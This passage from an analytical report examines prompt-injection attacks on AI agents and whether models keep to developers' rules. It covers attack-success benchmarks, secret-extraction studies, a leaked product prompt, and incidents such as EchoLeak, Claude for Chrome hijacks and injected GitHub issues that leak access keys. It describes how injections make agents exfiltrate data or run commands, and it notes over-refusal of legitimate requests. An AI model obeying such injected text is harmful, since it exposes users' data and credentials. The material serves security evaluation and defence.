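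Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But the rates average over every attempt, including beginners' mistakes and early drafts. A skilled attacker could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time against the same model, and Anthropic's September tests show how much results can depend on the attacker.

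### One set of models, two attackers

Those tests, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. Gray Swan trained an older version against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios. It later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks, and optimised it on the same scenarios.

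Each version made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting, with and without the injection detectors that Anthropic calls probes.

| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with detectors | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
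| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the stronger one. Sonnet 5, a less capable model than either, did best against both attackers when no detectors were running.

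Detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, but they helped much less over 200 attempts. With detectors on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of 40 against Fable 5.1.

### The older model behind Fable 5.1

Every successful attack behind the 56.87% for Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure doesn't really measure Fable 5.1. Under the stronger attacker, Anthropic's safety classifiers routed about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, as they do when a request looks like hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

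If all the successful attacks came from the 64% of requests that Opus 4.8 handled, it obeyed the attacker in about 89% of those requests (56.87 ÷ 64), which is close to the rate for Opus 5. The published figure for Fable 5.1 therefore averages Opus 4.8's high rate with the zero rate of a second model.

The 2,826 direct answers were not a random sample, because classifiers determined which requests Fable 5.1 would answer. An injection that tries to steal data or sabotage code may look like hacking, so the most dangerous attacks may have gone to Opus 4.8. If the direct answers had been a random sample of independent attempts, the true failure rate of Fable 5.1 would probably be below about 0.1%.

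The attacker's training may also have favoured Fable 5.1 in the results. Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models. If it did the same with the stronger version, the attacks would be better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5.1. The results therefore don't show whether Fable 5.1 can resist an attacker that has trained against it.

The same problem is more extreme in the older attacker's results. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the Fable 5.1 test and failed on 9.77% of them, while Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests and failed on none. Sonnet 5 had no fallback in that test, so its low failure rate reflects its own responses.

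A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1 can switch their work to a fallback model that is far easier to hijack. The fixed Gray Swan benchmark had not revealed this. Anthropic wrote that it was working on how its classifiers interact.

The system card for Fable 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These results may therefore not apply to the newer model.

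### Computer use, browsers and auto mode

Fable 5.1 did far better when it operated a graphical interface. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in two of the 2,800, a rate of 0.07%. One of those successes came through Opus 4.8. Shade succeeded five times against Opus 5, too few to distinguish it from Fable 5.1, and on 2.50% of attempts against Fable 5.

Shade was a strong test here because Gray Swan optimised it directly against the test cases. But the stronger version that was so effective in the coding test was built for coding. Opus 5 had also looked fairly secure as a coding agent until it was tested against that version, so the 0.07% figure may not hold against a stronger attacker built for this setting.

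In the browser test, Anthropic used attacks that professional red-teamers had developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. With safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%), and 21 of those successes came through a fallback model. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios.

Auto mode checks the content that enters the model and the actions the model tries to take. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to compare hotel prices, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a review. Detectors first inspect the page and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. If they miss it and the model tries to send the user's details to a stranger, a separate classifier examines that tool call and can block it.

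Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. If both layers missed the same attacks, one in ten would still get through.

The coding results give some reason to doubt that the model's failures and the detectors' failures are unrelated. Detectors reduced the stronger attacker's success rate by 80% against Opus 5 but by only 19% against Sonnet 5. The attacks that fooled Sonnet 5, the more resistant model, also seem to have been better at getting past the detectors. However, the detectors may work less well with Sonnet 5, and the comparison does not include the classifier that checks actions.

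The browser result is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt. The red-teamers wrote their attacks for Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them after seeing what auto mode blocked. The result of 0 of 110 is good, but it comes from stored attacks, a kind of evidence that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable for other defences.

### Whether real attackers have the same advantages

Anthropic considers its stronger coding attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic picture of the threat. The attacker practises on the test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the victim has set up the agent, and every extra attempt raises the risk of detection.

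The number of attempts explains why the attacker broke nearly every scenario, but not why 90.93% of individual attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Even against Fable 5.1 with detectors, about one attempt in eight succeeded.

Practice on the test scenarios could explain much more, and *AutoDojo* gives some idea of how well an attacker can do with less practice. Ma and colleagues built an attacker that has no information about which defence an agent uses or what its user will ask. It gets six rounds to improve an injection. In each round, a language model reviews the earlier attempts and writes a new version, then receives only a count of the users' tasks that version hijacked. The same injection has to work for many users, so the attacker cannot tailor it to a single request.

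The attack needs few runs of the agent. The three AgentDojo settings in the experiment have between 16 and 21 user tasks each, so six rounds take at most 126 runs for each injection, plus the runs needed to score the starting examples. The table shows the share of security cases in which the attack succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Stock attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
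| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

An attacker does not need an expensive model or many rounds to get such results. With the cheaper DeepSeek-v4-Flash writing the injections instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate against PIGuard was still 26.2%. Two rounds gave a rate of 26.0%, and doubling the number of rounds from six to 12 raised the rate only to 30.8%.

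System-level defences, including Progent and CaMeL, generally resisted adaptive attacks better than detectors did, though CaMeL again prevented the agent from completing many of its tasks. Stronger models also helped. PIGuard's failure rate under adaptive attack was 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the most capable model in the experiment. Those rates are much lower than 28.0%, but both were zero under the stock attack.

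Ma and colleagues also found that agents were easier to hijack when users left more decisions to them. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases. The difference still makes sense, because an agent that is supposed to follow a document's instructions has less reason to reject one that an attacker has added.

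These results weaken Anthropic's reply but don't refute it. *AutoDojo*'s attacker succeeded with a small budget and little information, but it practised on tasks from the same set used in the final test. Its success rate in the travel setting also rose from 8.6% to 15.7% when it could see which individual tasks it had hijacked and optimise against each one.

The reply is weakest for products that many customers use in the same form. An attacker can buy the same coding agent as everyone else and practise on it in private. The attacker then needs only one attempt on each victim, so a security team that watches for repeated failures may see nothing unusual. The competition also showed that attacks transfer between models, so practising on a similar agent may be enough.

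A victim's agent will still have different files, settings and tasks from the attacker's copy, and the provider may notice an account that keeps testing injections. Both obstacles could protect customers, but Anthropic's tests measure neither. These obstacles should matter most for a company that has built a private agent with unusual tools, which outsiders cannot buy or inspect, and Anthropic's reply is fairly convincing for such an agent.

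### Attacks hidden behind ordinary pop-ups

Web agents are also hard to defend because an attack on them need not contain an obviously malicious instruction. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested pop-ups that resemble everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's button leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file, but its destination appears only in the page's code, so a defence based on screenshots cannot identify it.

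The researchers made local copies of pages from ten websites and combined six pop-ups with three attack goals: getting the agent to download a file, type login details or grant a permission. They tested one agent that sees only screenshots and another that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. An adaptive attacker could revise each pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

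After adaptation, the attacks achieved their goal in about 92% of runs, averaged over the defences. Most of the defences had already failed before the attacks adapted, so this figure is weaker evidence of the effect of adaptation than it appears. With no defence, the fixed pop-ups succeeded in 89.3% of runs against the agent with the list and 92.0% against the one without it. Several detectors flagged none of the fixed pages.

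The few defences that had worked against fixed attacks failed more often when the attacker adapted. With SnapGuard, which checks screenshots, fixed attacks had succeeded in 15.9% of runs on the agent with the list, and the adaptive attacker raised that to 80.6%. SnapGuard's protection had come largely from measuring how visually complex the page was, not from recognising the deception. On the agent that saw only screenshots, the adaptive attacker raised the success rate against a defence that puts worked examples in the prompt from 36.9% to 69.8%.

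Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, so the results do not show how often the same pop-ups would work on a leading commercial agent. The attacks also transferred to agents running on two other open-weight models, succeeding in 84% to 95% of runs on average.

Zhang and colleagues retrained one of the detectors on their attack pages, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. But the detector also raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent. An agent that stops at most sign-in or cookie notices would be of little use on the web. The comparison used the fixed pop-ups, so the retrained detector was not tested against an attacker that adapts to it.

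### A test that would settle the question

Anthropic could close the largest gap in its results with two more runs. Its stronger coding attacker was tested against the injection detectors but not the action classifier, and the full auto mode was tested only against reused browser attacks. Gray Swan could train the stronger attacker against the full auto mode and report how often it still succeeds. A second run, in a closed test environment with the fallback switched off, would show whether Fable 5.1 can resist the attacks that the fallback sent to Opus 4.8.

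Answering Anthropic's objection about realism would take a larger experiment. An automated attacker would practise on its own copy of a commercial agent, with the provider's monitoring switched on. It would then get one attempt at each of several thousand other copies, whose files, tasks and settings it had never seen. Human red-teamers would do the same, since programs may miss attacks that people find.

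The testers would report how many agents the best attack hijacked, as well as the average across attacks. They would also have to count how often monitoring caught the attacker during practice and how many ordinary tasks the defence interrupted. Without those counts, a detector would look successful just for blocking most pop-ups.

Finally, they would repeat the experiment with ten and then a hundred times the practice budget. If the best attack still hijacked almost no agents, the recent gains would be hard to dismiss as a product of weak testing. If its success rate kept rising with the budget, the defences' low failure rates would mainly show that nobody had yet practised the attack enough.

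## Whether models keep to developers' own instructions

Developers also need their rules to hold against the people who use their products. In OpenAI's example, the developer of a maths tutor tells the model to help pupils without giving away the answer. This tutor has to do three different things:

- **Obey the rule under attack.** A pupil may argue for an hour, pose as a teacher or disguise a request for the answer as something else.
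- **Resolve ordinary conflicts.** A pupil with no thought of attacking anything may just ask for the answer. The model has to follow the developer's rule and still help.
- **Keep a secret.** If the developer has pasted an answer key into the system prompt, the model has to check the pupil's work against the key without revealing it.

Most published tests measure only one of these, and a good result on one says little about the others.

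### The 99.99% score

OpenAI's 99.99% figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from its instruction-hierarchy test, which measures whether the model follows rules under attack. In the test, GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training, attempts direct prompt injections. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, so it can no longer show whether the next model is better.

The score is an average over single attempts, so Astra failed about once in 10,000. If attempts were independent, a user who made 5,000 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Failures probably cluster in a few rules, which would make those rules much weaker than this estimate suggests and most others safer. OpenAI published how success changes with the number of attempts for jailbreaks, but gave only the average for this test.

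A low average failure rate can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but OpenAI says only that one known class of direct attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. If that class succeeded 5% of the time and made up 1% of the attacks, it would account for the entire 0.05%, and a user who knew about it would succeed about once in twenty tries.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red is weak at carrying out attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited reach with attacks hidden in images. OpenAI relies on human testers for both. A tutoring session is a long conversation, and pupils often photograph their homework, so the tutor's developer would want to know about both kinds of attack.

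Half the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI does not report using such an attacker in the hierarchy test. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the subject. These lower scores do not measure what GPT-Red misses, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models and target OpenAI's safety rules rather than a developer's. A hierarchy test with an unfamiliar attacker would measure that.

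### Requests that conflict with a rule

Most users are not attackers, and academic benchmarks better show how models handle their requests. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, five times each. In each conflict, the system prompt sets a rule and the user sends one message that asks the model to break it, either openly or by implication. For instance, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples.

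The table shows how often models kept to the system prompt.

| What the rule restricts | Mean of 32 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 72.6% |
| Inputs to a tool | 91.5% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 74.9% |
| Wording and format | 84.5% | 97.9% | 91.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 55.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
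| Which tools to call | 71.0% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| All rules | 84.6% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 60.4% |

Opus 4.6 broke almost one in five rules about which tools to call, which the bottom row doesn't show. Across all the tests, the models obeyed a ban on every tool call only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one particular tool. Developers can enforce a ban on every tool call themselves by not connecting any tools.

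Opus 4.6 also resisted every malicious instruction that McCauley and colleagues placed in tool results, so it did better against third parties than against its own users. Grok 4.20 kept to the system prompt 92.7% of the time but resisted only 61.2% of the instructions in tool results. Models that keep to the system prompt usually also resist instructions in tool results, but a developer can't infer one from the other.

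How often models obeyed a rule depended heavily on its wording. When the system prompt stated the rule plainly, models obeyed it 78.3% of the time when users directly asked them to break it. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, and the score fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass the third version, models had to obey the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so some failures may have been correct refusals in the wrong words.

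McCauley and colleagues tested models on one user message at a time, so their results do not show whether models keep following a rule through a long conversation. The models they tested came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### More than two ranks

A real product may combine a company policy, a team's settings, instructions for each tool and the user's preferences. The number of pairs that can conflict grows quickly as ranks are added. *n* ranks form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for the five levels in OpenAI's Model Spec and 66 for twelve levels.

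Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested models on 853 tasks with up to twelve ranks of instructions. In a typical coding task, the model is given twelve style instructions, each tagged with its rank, and must write a short program. One instruction may specify two-space indentation and a higher-ranking one four-space. None of the instructions is disguised or meant to trick the model.

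Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 42.7% of tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the score of over 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks of instruction, such as attempts to extract a system prompt.

The contrast exaggerates the difference, because a model fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. In a coding task, it must follow about six instructions and write a program that works. GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of the coding tasks when it reasoned at length. If its mistakes were independent and its programs always worked, it could reach that score by following each instruction 92% of the time. Flaws in the test explain only part of the shortfall, since the researchers' own checks suggest that a score of at least about 80% is attainable.

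Extra ranks seem to reduce accuracy in themselves. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of instructions to follow constant and went from six ranks without conflicts to twelve ranks with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. They also changed the numbers in the tags while keeping their order, which should make no difference. GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of tasks, though some of that may be normal variation between runs.

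All the conflicting instructions in this test are in one message, so the model cannot use the system and user roles it learned in training. The test therefore measures how well models apply a ranking that a developer invents. A developer who needs twelve ranks should have ordinary software resolve the conflicts first and send the model only the instructions that still apply.

### Why models side with the user

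*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, wording and style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models favoured the system prompt more strongly.

When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal activations which instruction it would follow, and by altering those activations they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tried this on one small model and four conflicts. If the result holds more widely, the failure lies partly in how a model prioritises two instructions it has interpreted correctly, which training may be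 able to change.

Developers often use a language model to score another model's answers, and these judges can make the same mistake. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that they tend to favour answers that follow the user and break the system prompt. On one set of simple conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who tests a product with such a judge may get a high score for the wrong behaviour. McCauley and colleagues also used a judge for some of their tests, but they gave it a detailed rubric and compared 300 of its verdicts with human ones, all of which matched.

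### Wrongly refused requests

A tutoring model could avoid giving away answers by refusing every question, so McCauley and colleagues also tested requests that were compatible with the system prompt. On average, the models handled 96.6% of these correctly, compared with 84.6% of the requests that conflicted with it. The remaining 3.4% includes failures of every kind, so wrongful refusals must be rarer than that on average, though a few of the 32 models could still refuse far too often.

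*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter check. Its test suite of about 1,750 cases covers all ten pairings of five instruction ranks. Each conflict has a control in which compatible text replaces the conflicting text and everything else stays the same. A model that passes the conflict case but refuses the control has probably learned to react to the prompt's surface features.

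OpenAI warned that some of the high scores against jailbreaks for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The 99.99% figure for Astra has no matching figure for harmless requests under the same developer rules.

### Keeping a secret

Models can do well at guarding a password on a fixed benchmark, though an attacker who can keep adapting is harder to resist. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 and 0.99 on two versions of Gandalf, a test based on a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password.

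In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second language model then tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting the most successful ones and trying new approaches when it got stuck. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends.

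The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The table shows the round in which each defence first let through a reply scoring at least 0.9 out of 1, the score for a reply that contains all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
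| Describing an instruction hierarchy in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | held for 500 |
| All of the defences together | held for 500 |

The ninth configuration combined everything except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1, below the 0.3 given for a single secret, so no secret got out. The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is therefore too strong, at least if "broke" means losing a secret.

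An output filter is ordinary code that checks the model's reply before the user sees it. The filter tested by Deep and colleagues blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, whatever attack had produced it. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

The perfect result covers only exact copies of the secret, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact matches. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Their experiment shows that a filter reliably stops exact copies, which is more than any single instruction to the model achieved. They do not report how many legitimate replies the filter blocked.

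A filter also needs something specific to match. It can block a password or the exact text of an answer key, but it cannot detect a hint that reveals the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three secrets with their normal safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, or 100 attacks, while Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Sonnet 4.6 may have lasted longer partly because it was a worse attacker.

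These leaks are consistent with Astra's score, because all three models are older than Astra and this part of the study used no defence, not even a rule telling the model to keep the secrets. The leaks show what can happen when a developer assumes that a model will recognise and protect a credential without being told to. The hierarchy that lasted 247 rounds was only described in the prompt, a method OpenAI had already found in 2024 to work far less well than training. A fair comparison would give a current model an explicit secrecy rule and let an adaptive attacker make thousands of attempts.

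### The leak of Claude Fable 5.2's prompt

Even model developers have trouble keeping a system prompt private. In November 2026, within hours of the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, a hacker known as Pliny posted what appeared to be its full product prompt. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, put its length at 953,659 characters. The version Anthropic had published had 31,881. Descriptions of 128 tools and 44 sets of task-specific instructions made up about four fifths of the longer text.

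凤凰网 does not explain how Pliny extracted the prompt and quotes no confirmation from Anthropic. It also reports a smaller leak, in which Pliny hid a remark about liking turtles in a tag that Claude normally does not discuss. Claude twice replied that the message was blank, but answered "turtles" when Pliny asked it to guess a favourite animal.

The consequences of such a leak depend on what the prompt contains. According to the report, Fable 5.2's prompt tells the model to refuse money transfers even when the user authorises them. Users who read that rule can argue against it, but they gain no access to anything. The product also blocks commands that delete files on a user's computer until the user approves, and publishing the prompt does not disable that block. A password in the prompt would have been compromised as soon as the prompt was published.

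Deep and colleagues advise developers to keep credentials out of prompts. The model can ask a separate service to look up an order or check a pupil's answer, and the service can use the credentials without showing them to the model. A developer should write the rest of the prompt assuming that users will eventually read it.

### What providers tell developers

OpenAI says its models "are trained to follow" its ranking of instructions and describes what a model "should" do when they conflict. Neither statement commits the company to any failure rate.

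Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists behaviour that developers may see, such as an agent that stops before finishing its work, and suggests text to add to the system prompt. It also reports that, in Anthropic's tests, telling the model to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking when the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, was at medium or above. The guide tells developers to check changes to this setting against their own tests.

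The guide also has a section on reviewing instructions written for earlier models. A system prompt that worked on Fable 5.1 may need changes for Fable 5.2, so a developer's test results from one version may not hold for the next.

Anthropic can be much more definite about behaviour that software controls. If a developer edits the system prompt partway through a conversation and then sends the model's earlier reasoning back, the request can fail with a specific error code, which the developer can write a program to handle. When a model ignores a line of the system prompt, the developer gets no such error and may never find out that the user received a wrong answer.

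### What a dependable guarantee would specify

A guarantee that developers could build on would have to name the kind of rule it covers, because the same model can keep to its permitted topics and still call a forbidden tool. It would also need to state:

- the exact model version and effort setting, any fallback model, and how long the provider will keep them available
- the number of ranks and the longest system prompt it covers
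- what the attacker knows, how many attempts and turns the attacker gets, and whether images count
- the share of deployments in which the attacker succeeds at least once
- the share of matched harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses

Anyone guaranteeing that a model will keep a secret would have to specify whether a paraphrase or a partial hint counts as a leak. Most developers will find it easier not to give the model the secret.

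For the maths tutor, a provider might promise that a pupil who has read the system prompt and holds 100 conversations of up to 50 turns will get a forbidden answer in at most one deployment in a thousand. To support that promise with 95% confidence, the provider would need to attack about 3,000 independent deployments, using all 100 conversations on each, and see no failures. A perfect score on the 499 system-prompt conflicts in IH-Benchmark would support a maximum failure rate of only about 0.6%, and only for users who send a single message.

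## What has happened in deployed products

Without such a guarantee, customers have to judge the risk partly from what has gone wrong in products already on sale. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, and news reports often mix them up.

When researchers demonstrate an attack on a shipped product, they show that it is possible, not that any criminal has used it, and they choose products and settings where they expect to succeed. Attack attempts in the wild, such as web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents, show that someone wants to hijack agents, but a page can stay online for months without hijacking any. Confirming harm requires an identified victim, a loss, and evidence that an agent caused the loss by following injected text. In public challenges, strangers attack a working agent, and the organisers count the failures as well as the successes. Each challenge covers only one setup,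 though, and someone with a valuable attack may prefer not to reveal it.

Published reports contain many demonstrations and attempts but very little confirmed harm.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, chats and documents. A crafted email could silently extract confidential data without a click from the victim, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026).

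To steal a company's data through Copilot, an attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own files and follow the instructions. It could then put private data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser would send that data out by loading the image. Copilot therefore combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

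Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said that no customer had been affected, which it was in the best position to know but outsiders could not check. EchoLeak is strong evidence that an ordinary office product could leak data without any mistake by its user, though it does not show that this happened to anyone. The fix blocked only one way of getting data out of one assistant, and suppliers' fixes for such leaks are usually this narrow.

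### Claude for Chrome and other browser agents

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on web pages where the user is logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed how another extension could make it act without the user's involvement. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, unpacked the current version and confirmed the flaw.

The extension has nine built-in tasks, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Clicking a button on Claude's website starts a task, but the extension did not check whether a person or a program had clicked. Any other extension that could run code on that website could therefore fake the click. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", Claude ran the task without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's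 severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

Manifold had reported this on 21 May, along with a setting that could start the extension with its permission checks off. Outsiders could not use that setting directly, but it would make any future flaw that exposed it much worse. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and closed them. It said it was already tracking the fake clicks under an earlier report, and that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had asked it to run unattended. Eight releases later, the relevant code had not changed, and Anthropic had not issued a patch by 14 July. The Hacker News reported no victims.

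The earlier report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw that the security firm LayerX found in late April. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported that it let any other plugin hijack the user's AI. In May, Anthropic responded by restricting other programs to the nine tasks, so an attacker could no longer write the instructions, but the fake click still worked. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also patched a separate flaw that let any website insert prompts into the extension. Similar flaws therefore recurred, one of them because a fix was incomplete.

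Manifold calls the flaw it found indirect prompt injection. That stretches the term, because the attacker supplies no text and only triggers a prompt that Anthropic wrote. The attack worked with every Claude model Manifold tried. Training a model to resist malicious instructions would not have helped, but Manifold says one line of code would. Defences in the software around a model also depend on that software being correct.

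In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the security company Zenity had hijacked Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas through hostile emails and posts on X. Zenity showed that the attacks could lead to account takeovers, phishing and unauthorised Amazon purchases. It had told Anthropic and OpenAI about the flaws in late 2025 and early 2026, but they were still unpatched. According to Notebookcheck, the attack on Claude defeated the mode that asks the user for permission. Notebookcheck also reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August. The closure would end the danger to Atlas users but would not show whether OpenAI could have fixed the flaw.

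*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups the Manifold finding with three others from the same ten days in July. According to Adversa AI, a security company, the findings involved ChatGPT's connections to other services and the poisoning of an agent's memory, among other things. Four findings in ten days show that many researchers are looking for vulnerabilities and readily find them, but not how often criminals do the same.

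Researchers at the University of Washington reached a similar view of browser agents in April. They got one website to steal information from another embedded in it, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, which supports limiting an agent's access however well its model resists attacks. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior authors, concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

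### Coding agents

In December 2025, Aikido Security described a pattern it called PromptPwnd, in which software companies let AI agents handle text that anyone can submit. One example was the public code repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Users report bugs there by filing an "issue", and the AI agent that read these issues had the repository's access keys.

According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the Aikido researcher Rein Daelman showed that hidden instructions in an issue could make the agent run commands and leak those keys, which included credentials for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. An attacker with such keys might have been able to tamper with software that many other people install. Google patched its repository within four days, but this did not protect other companies that had built the same pattern into their own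 systems on GitHub and GitLab.

Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a run of vulnerabilities in coding agents disclosed in August 2025. An injection could make the agent Amp change its own configuration so that it could run new commands, a flaw its developer fixed. Another agent, Devin, had no protection against injections that ran commands.

Agents also read configuration files automatically when they open a project. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes two related flaws the firm found in Claude Code. In one, a project's settings could run an attacker's command before the developer had seen the file. The other could send the developer's session through an attacker's server and capture access keys. Anthropic patched both, but Check Point says several other coding agents also trust project files. Google patched a maximum-severity flaw in Gemini CLI in April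 2026, months after its response to Aikido.

Months after Check Point's discovery, a confirmed attack used a self-spreading program that planted itself inside Claude Code and other coding tools on real machines. The program behaved like ordinary malware hiding in a new place, so its spread doesn't measure how often models obey injected text. If a settings file runs a command before the model reads anything, the command runs without the model being fooled. This distinction determines who can fix the problem, though it makes no practical difference to a developer whose keys have been stolen.

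### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud computing company had been prompting AI agents to disclose sensitive local data and their operating instructions. After the case came to light in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud described the practice as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop.

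A service has an obvious reason to identify its visitors, and an agent that reveals its instructions identifies itself. But the agent's user has not agreed to hand over computer files, so the possible loss is the same as in a criminal attack, whatever the service's motive.

Alibaba Cloud's promise also differs from the fixes for EchoLeak and Gemini CLI because it changes only the sender's behaviour. An agent that would have answered the company's prompts would presumably still answer similar ones from another website. The company admitted sending the prompts, but that does not establish that any agent handed over data.

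### What security firms have found on the web

Several companies have looked for injections that strangers planted on public web pages. Google scanned an archive of the web. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* and Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describe malicious sites. Check Point counted what its own products detected.

| Observer | What it counted | Where it looked | Did attacks succeed? |
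|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Injections by purpose, and growth in malicious ones | Archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month | Not measured |
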